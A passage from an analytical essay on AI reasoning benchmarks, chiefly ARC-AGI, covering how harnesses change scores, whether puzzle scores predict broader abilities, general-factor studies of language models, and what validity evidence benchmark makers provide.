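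The three models score within three points of one another with adapters, but as much as 31 points apart with the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 moves ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. All three can evidently work out nearly all the games when they keep their reasoning, so their Standard scores seem to depend largely on how well they keep notes. Keeping notes is useful for any task too long for a model's memory, but it is a different skill from discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game. The Standard score therefore has doubtful construct validity as a measure of rule discovery.

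### Harnesses that turn the rules into a program

Some outside developers have built harnesses that do much more than preserve a model's memory. These harnesses have the model write the rules of each game as a program that predicts what each move will do. The model checks the predictions against the frames it has already seen and revises the program when one is wrong. Once the predictions are reliable, the model can search inside the program for a winning sequence of moves and then play it in the real game. The scoring formula does not count moves made in the program, so the model can try thousands of them without lowering its efficiency score.

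Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes code for how those properties change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%.

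Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, replacing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 or raising Sol's reasoning effort, and kept the better result. This makes the figures somewhat higher than first attempts would give, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference for Sol. A more serious limitation is that anyone can study the public games. To make this point, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

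The technical report gives mixed evidence on whether such harnesses help with new games. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. It lets the model run Python code to search the record of its own moves and observations, so old frames don't fill its memory. ARC Prize then tested the harness on games the researchers had not seen. On a version of one, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another, BP35, it scored 0.0% both times.

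The specially built harness seems to help with some new games and not with others. ARC Prize concludes that success with such a harness doesn't carry over from familiar games to new ones, but it did carry over to TR87, which was not among the three games the researchers worked with. The evidence does support ARC Prize's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, since the model could not have scored 97.1% on TR87 otherwise.

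The 2026 contest gives better evidence, because entries play hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running an open model for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The system tests each idea about a game with a short series of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files. It can still use these files when the earlier conversation no longer fits in the model's memory. The system doesn't train on the test games, so everything it learns about them must be stored in the conversation or the files.

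These entries show that a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 can work on games its developers have never seen. But they don't answer ARC Prize's main objection, that a high score with such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. Icecuber's hand-written grid operations raised the same issue in 2020, although a harness that prompts a model to write and test a program contains much less of the solution.

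Techniques that start in the harness can also become part of the model over time. The technical report gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for getting language models to write out intermediate steps. Developers later built this kind of reasoning into the models. Something similar may be happening with programs that encode a game's rules. ARC Prize found that, even without a tool for running code, Astra wrote its notes in its own compact notation, which recorded where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make next.

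When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model built more elaborate tools. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another script checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

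### The efficiency gap that closed

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected the opposite. It thought that even a model that solved a game would probably need many more moves than people to explore it.

ARC Prize says that brute-force systems still need far more moves than people. For frontier models, it now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that has worked out a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The extra exploration that ARC Prize expected mostly didn't appear. Scores for smaller models are consistent with a sharp divide. For example, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's results table.

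A model that makes few moves can still be expensive to run. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished. Move counts also don't adjust for what a model learned beforehand from similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on a private collection of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, which may be a sign of such training.

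ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is an artificial general intelligence. It says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are small, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal, which is rarely the case outside a game.

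The benchmark also has little left to measure in the strongest models when they use adapters. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. In September, ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Such tasks may be hard to score, because a tester can check a grid against an answer or count the moves in a game, but has no answer key for a new idea.

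## Whether scores in a closed domain predict abilities outside it

Many people take a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's games as evidence of what a model can do elsewhere, though ARC Prize itself doesn't treat such a score as proof of general intelligence. Psychologists draw a similar conclusion about people who do well on Raven's matrices, and they have good evidence for it, but the evidence for machines is weaker. General-purpose language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but a system built for a single puzzle format can score well on it and be unable to do anything else.

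### Why a puzzle score is informative about people

People rarely need to complete a matrix of shapes outside a test, but Raven's matrices are useful because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single "general factor" accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Tests of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, are usually among the best indicators of this factor, and Raven's is a well-established test of that kind.

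If two scores *x* and *y* are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is *r*, the best straight-line prediction of one from the other is

$$\hat{y} = r\,x.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one test will score, on average, about one above average on the other. Individual scores vary widely around that prediction, with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the original, so the first score predicts a group's average much better than any one person's score.

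The prediction also assumes that people come to the test with little practice, since extensive practice would ruin it, as Mitchell points out.

### Similar scores from very different machines

Machines with similar scores on a reasoning test can differ in their other abilities far more than people with similar Raven's scores do, because machines can differ more in what they have practised. The Tiny Recursive Model, which trained only on puzzles, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, not far below the 53% of OpenAI's released o3. But o3 could also write programs and answer questions about history, while the smaller network could only fill in grids.

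An ARC score therefore can't predict other abilities unless one knows what kind of system produced it. Among systems of one kind, such as general-purpose language models, scores might still predict other abilities if the models that do better on the puzzles also do better on other tasks.

### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the public scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, history, law and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. The researchers then estimated each test's loading λ, which is its correlation with the general factor. The factor's share of the variation in scores is the average of the squared loadings:

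$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\lambda_i^2 = \frac{7.87}{12} \approx 66\%.$$

This general factor is stronger than the one found in people, but part of the difference comes from how the models were tested. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more similar to one another than those in a full human intelligence test. None of them measured spatial ability or used matrix puzzles, so the study can't show whether scores on visual puzzles correlate with the other scores.

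The correlations didn't always match what the tests were supposed to measure. HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene, correlated at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics questions, though both were meant to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which was classified as a reading test.

Other analyses also find that scores rise together, though the strength of the pattern varies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis with an average correlation of 0.56. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variation, but across only 19 models and five benchmarks. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

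*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that one main component accounted for about half of the variation in scores across a larger collection of benchmarks. A second, much weaker component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Relative to their overall level, the Claude models of the time did well on tasks such as operating a computer but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. Vision was therefore one of the abilities that departed from the general pattern, which is a reason for caution about visual puzzles in particular.

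### Why the scores rise together

Newer language models tend to be better at almost everything because developers train them with more data and computing power, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if the benchmarks test different abilities. Using rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores, Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that correlations will tend to be higher for benchmarks with results from many years of models, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

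Epoch AI's analysis of components contrasts two explanations, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent one, they have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce much the same table of scores. If the deep explanation is right, a higher ARC score is a sign of progress even on tasks that nobody trained the model to do, but if the contingent one is right, it may only show that the developer worked on ARC-like puzzles as well as on other things. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

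Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the names of benchmarks predict which ones agree. They applied two criteria from psychological testing. Convergent validity requires tests of the same concept to agree, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with tests of different concepts. Reasoning benchmarks met the first criterion but not the second, since they ranked models in much the same order as knowledge benchmarks did.

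In one comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format also predicted agreement between benchmarks, about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A correlation between ARC and another reasoning test would therefore be weak evidence that both measure abstraction. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before making these comparisons, so that effect could be hiding a real difference between reasoning and knowledge.

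### How closely ARC follows other tests

In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound", because the winners of the 2025 contest had needed so many synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. But those examples taught models about grid puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether models that know more about other subjects also do better on ARC. Testing that would require comparing how ARC and tests of other subjects rank the same models. Average scores aren't enough, because two tests can differ greatly in difficulty and still rank models in the same order. The comparison is also harder now that leading models score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, because their scores vary little.

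Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 among the 59 benchmarks that make up its overall capability index. ARC scores therefore correlate with the index partly because they are used to calculate it, so the correlation isn't independent evidence that ARC scores predict other abilities.

The ARC tests can at least be compared with one another. In ARC Prize's results table, 19 entries up to late November 2026 have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. These scores give a rank correlation of 0.89. Among the ten entries that scored below 85% on ARC-AGI-2, it is only 0.56, so much of the agreement comes from the large gap between strong and weak models.

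Predictions of individual scores can be far off even when the rank correlation is high. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 4 Argon 91.3%, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table are 7.78% and 97.46%. Part of that gap comes from the harness, since Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard one. The remaining gap is about 42 points, even though the two models have nearly equal ARC-AGI-2 scores and both benchmarks come from the same organisation and assume only core knowledge.

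### From rendered shapes to photographs

Researchers took designs that had nearly solved CLEVR and tested them on questions about photographs. In 2019, Hudson and Manning, who had designed MAC, released GQA, a set of questions that a program generates from scene graphs of real photographs. MAC had scored 98.9% on CLEVR but scored about 54% on GQA. A network that was given only the question scored about 42% on GQA, and people scored 89%.

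MAC was retrained on GQA's questions, so the result tests whether its design suited photographs, not whether a network trained on CLEVR could apply what it had learned to them. Photographs also contain far more kinds of object than CLEVR's three shapes, which makes recognising objects much harder. MAC still did better than the other systems in the first GQA comparison. CLEVR had helped identify a promising design, but MAC's 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR did not predict how well that design would do on photographs.

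In 2025, Yunfei Xie and colleagues reported that training a general vision-language model on simple games such as Snake made it better at mathematics questions with pictures, while its performance on general visual benchmarks stayed about the same. Training in a closed domain can therefore improve some abilities outside it without improving vision in general. This does not show that scores in the domain predict those abilities. Training could help every model a little even if the scores were a poor guide to which model is best at other tasks.

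### A proof and a 7.8% score

In July 2026, one model produced impressive mathematics but scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for about 50 years. The conjecture is about networks of points and links that stay connected when any one link is removed. It states that every such network has a collection of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces use each edge twice, because each edge belongs to exactly two faces.

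The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from the time, Alberto asked how a model that could do such mathematics could fail at games that ordinary people can play.

A general weakness at abstraction does not explain the mismatch well, since GPT-5.6 also scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The model could not have recalled a finished proof, because nobody had one, but it could draw on a vast mathematical literature. The games, however, were designed to make specialist knowledge useless. The mismatch is therefore probably partly due to the difference between extending a well-documented subject and exploring an unfamiliar world.

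The two results also measure success differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the proof took 64 subagents, working in parallel, just under an hour. OpenAI needed one success on one problem. If 64 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%.$$

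The subagents may have divided the work instead of making separate attempts, but extra agents can help either way, as long as someone or something can recognise a correct proof. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, averages performance over all its games and penalises wasted moves. An agent that finished every level with 3.6 times the human number of moves would score only about 7.7%, so Alberto is wrong to read 7.8% as the share of games solved.

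ARC Prize's analysis, which Alberto quotes, found that Sol almost always figured out how a game worked but lost during planning and execution. This fits well with the finding that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning. But even with OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol scored about ten points below the average person on the public games, so some weakness in planning probably remained.

By September, ARC Prize had recorded near-perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter harness, so the mismatch lasted about two months. The low score reflected a real weakness in how Sol played long, unfamiliar games. But anyone who concluded from it in July that the model could not prove a major theorem would have been wrong.

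### The evidence a test maker owes

Anyone who claims that a benchmark measures a broad ability should provide evidence for the claim. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks and made eight recommendations for how to do this. The table compares CLEVR and the original ARC with seven of them. It omits the one about documenting reused data, which matters little here because both benchmarks were built from scratch.

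| Recommendation | CLEVR | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability and its parts | Separate scores for counting, comparing and other skills | A detailed theory of intelligence, but one overall score |
| Measure only that ability | Simple scenes and a question-only baseline, though some wording still reveals answers | No answer choices, but one wrong cell fails a task |
| Choose representative items | Random samples from a known generator | Hand-made tasks, with no defined set of possible tasks to sample from |
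| Prepare for contamination | Unreleased test answers, but public training and validation answers | Semi-private and private tasks |
| Use statistics to compare models | About 150,000 test questions | 100 or 120 tasks in each hidden set |
| Analyse errors | Extensive, including searches for wrong rules | Mostly by other researchers for the grid puzzles; by ARC Prize for the games |
| Justify the claim about the ability | A diagnostic tool to use alongside other datasets | An argument from theory, plus tests on people |

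CLEVR holds up well partly because its makers claimed little about what its scores show. Problems arose when other researchers treated a score near 100% as a sign of general visual reasoning. Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

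ARC protects its tasks better, but small test sets limit what its scores can show. Treating 120 tasks as a random sample, the standard error of a score *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{120}},$$

which is about two percentage points when *p* is 95%. GPT-6.2's lead of two points over Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore too small to establish which model is better at such tasks. ARC Prize's results table gives no margins of error, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

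The claims made for ARC are also broader than those made for CLEVR. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that ARC's makers present it as a test of general abstraction and reasoning, although its tasks, like Raven's, cover only one part of reasoning and are close to perception. Scientists, for example, usually state their hypotheses and evidence in language, which ARC deliberately excludes. ARC may still be a good test of solving grid puzzles or learning from a few examples, but predictions about scientific reasoning need separate evidence.

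Such evidence is uncommon for benchmarks of any kind. In the review, 35.2% of articles compared their benchmark with others that measure similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. A useful study of ARC would take models of similar age and size, some trained heavily on grid puzzles and some not, and test whether their ARC scores predicted success at unfamiliar work outside the grids better than their scores on a knowledge test did. Epoch AI similarly suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it follows the general pattern. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them.
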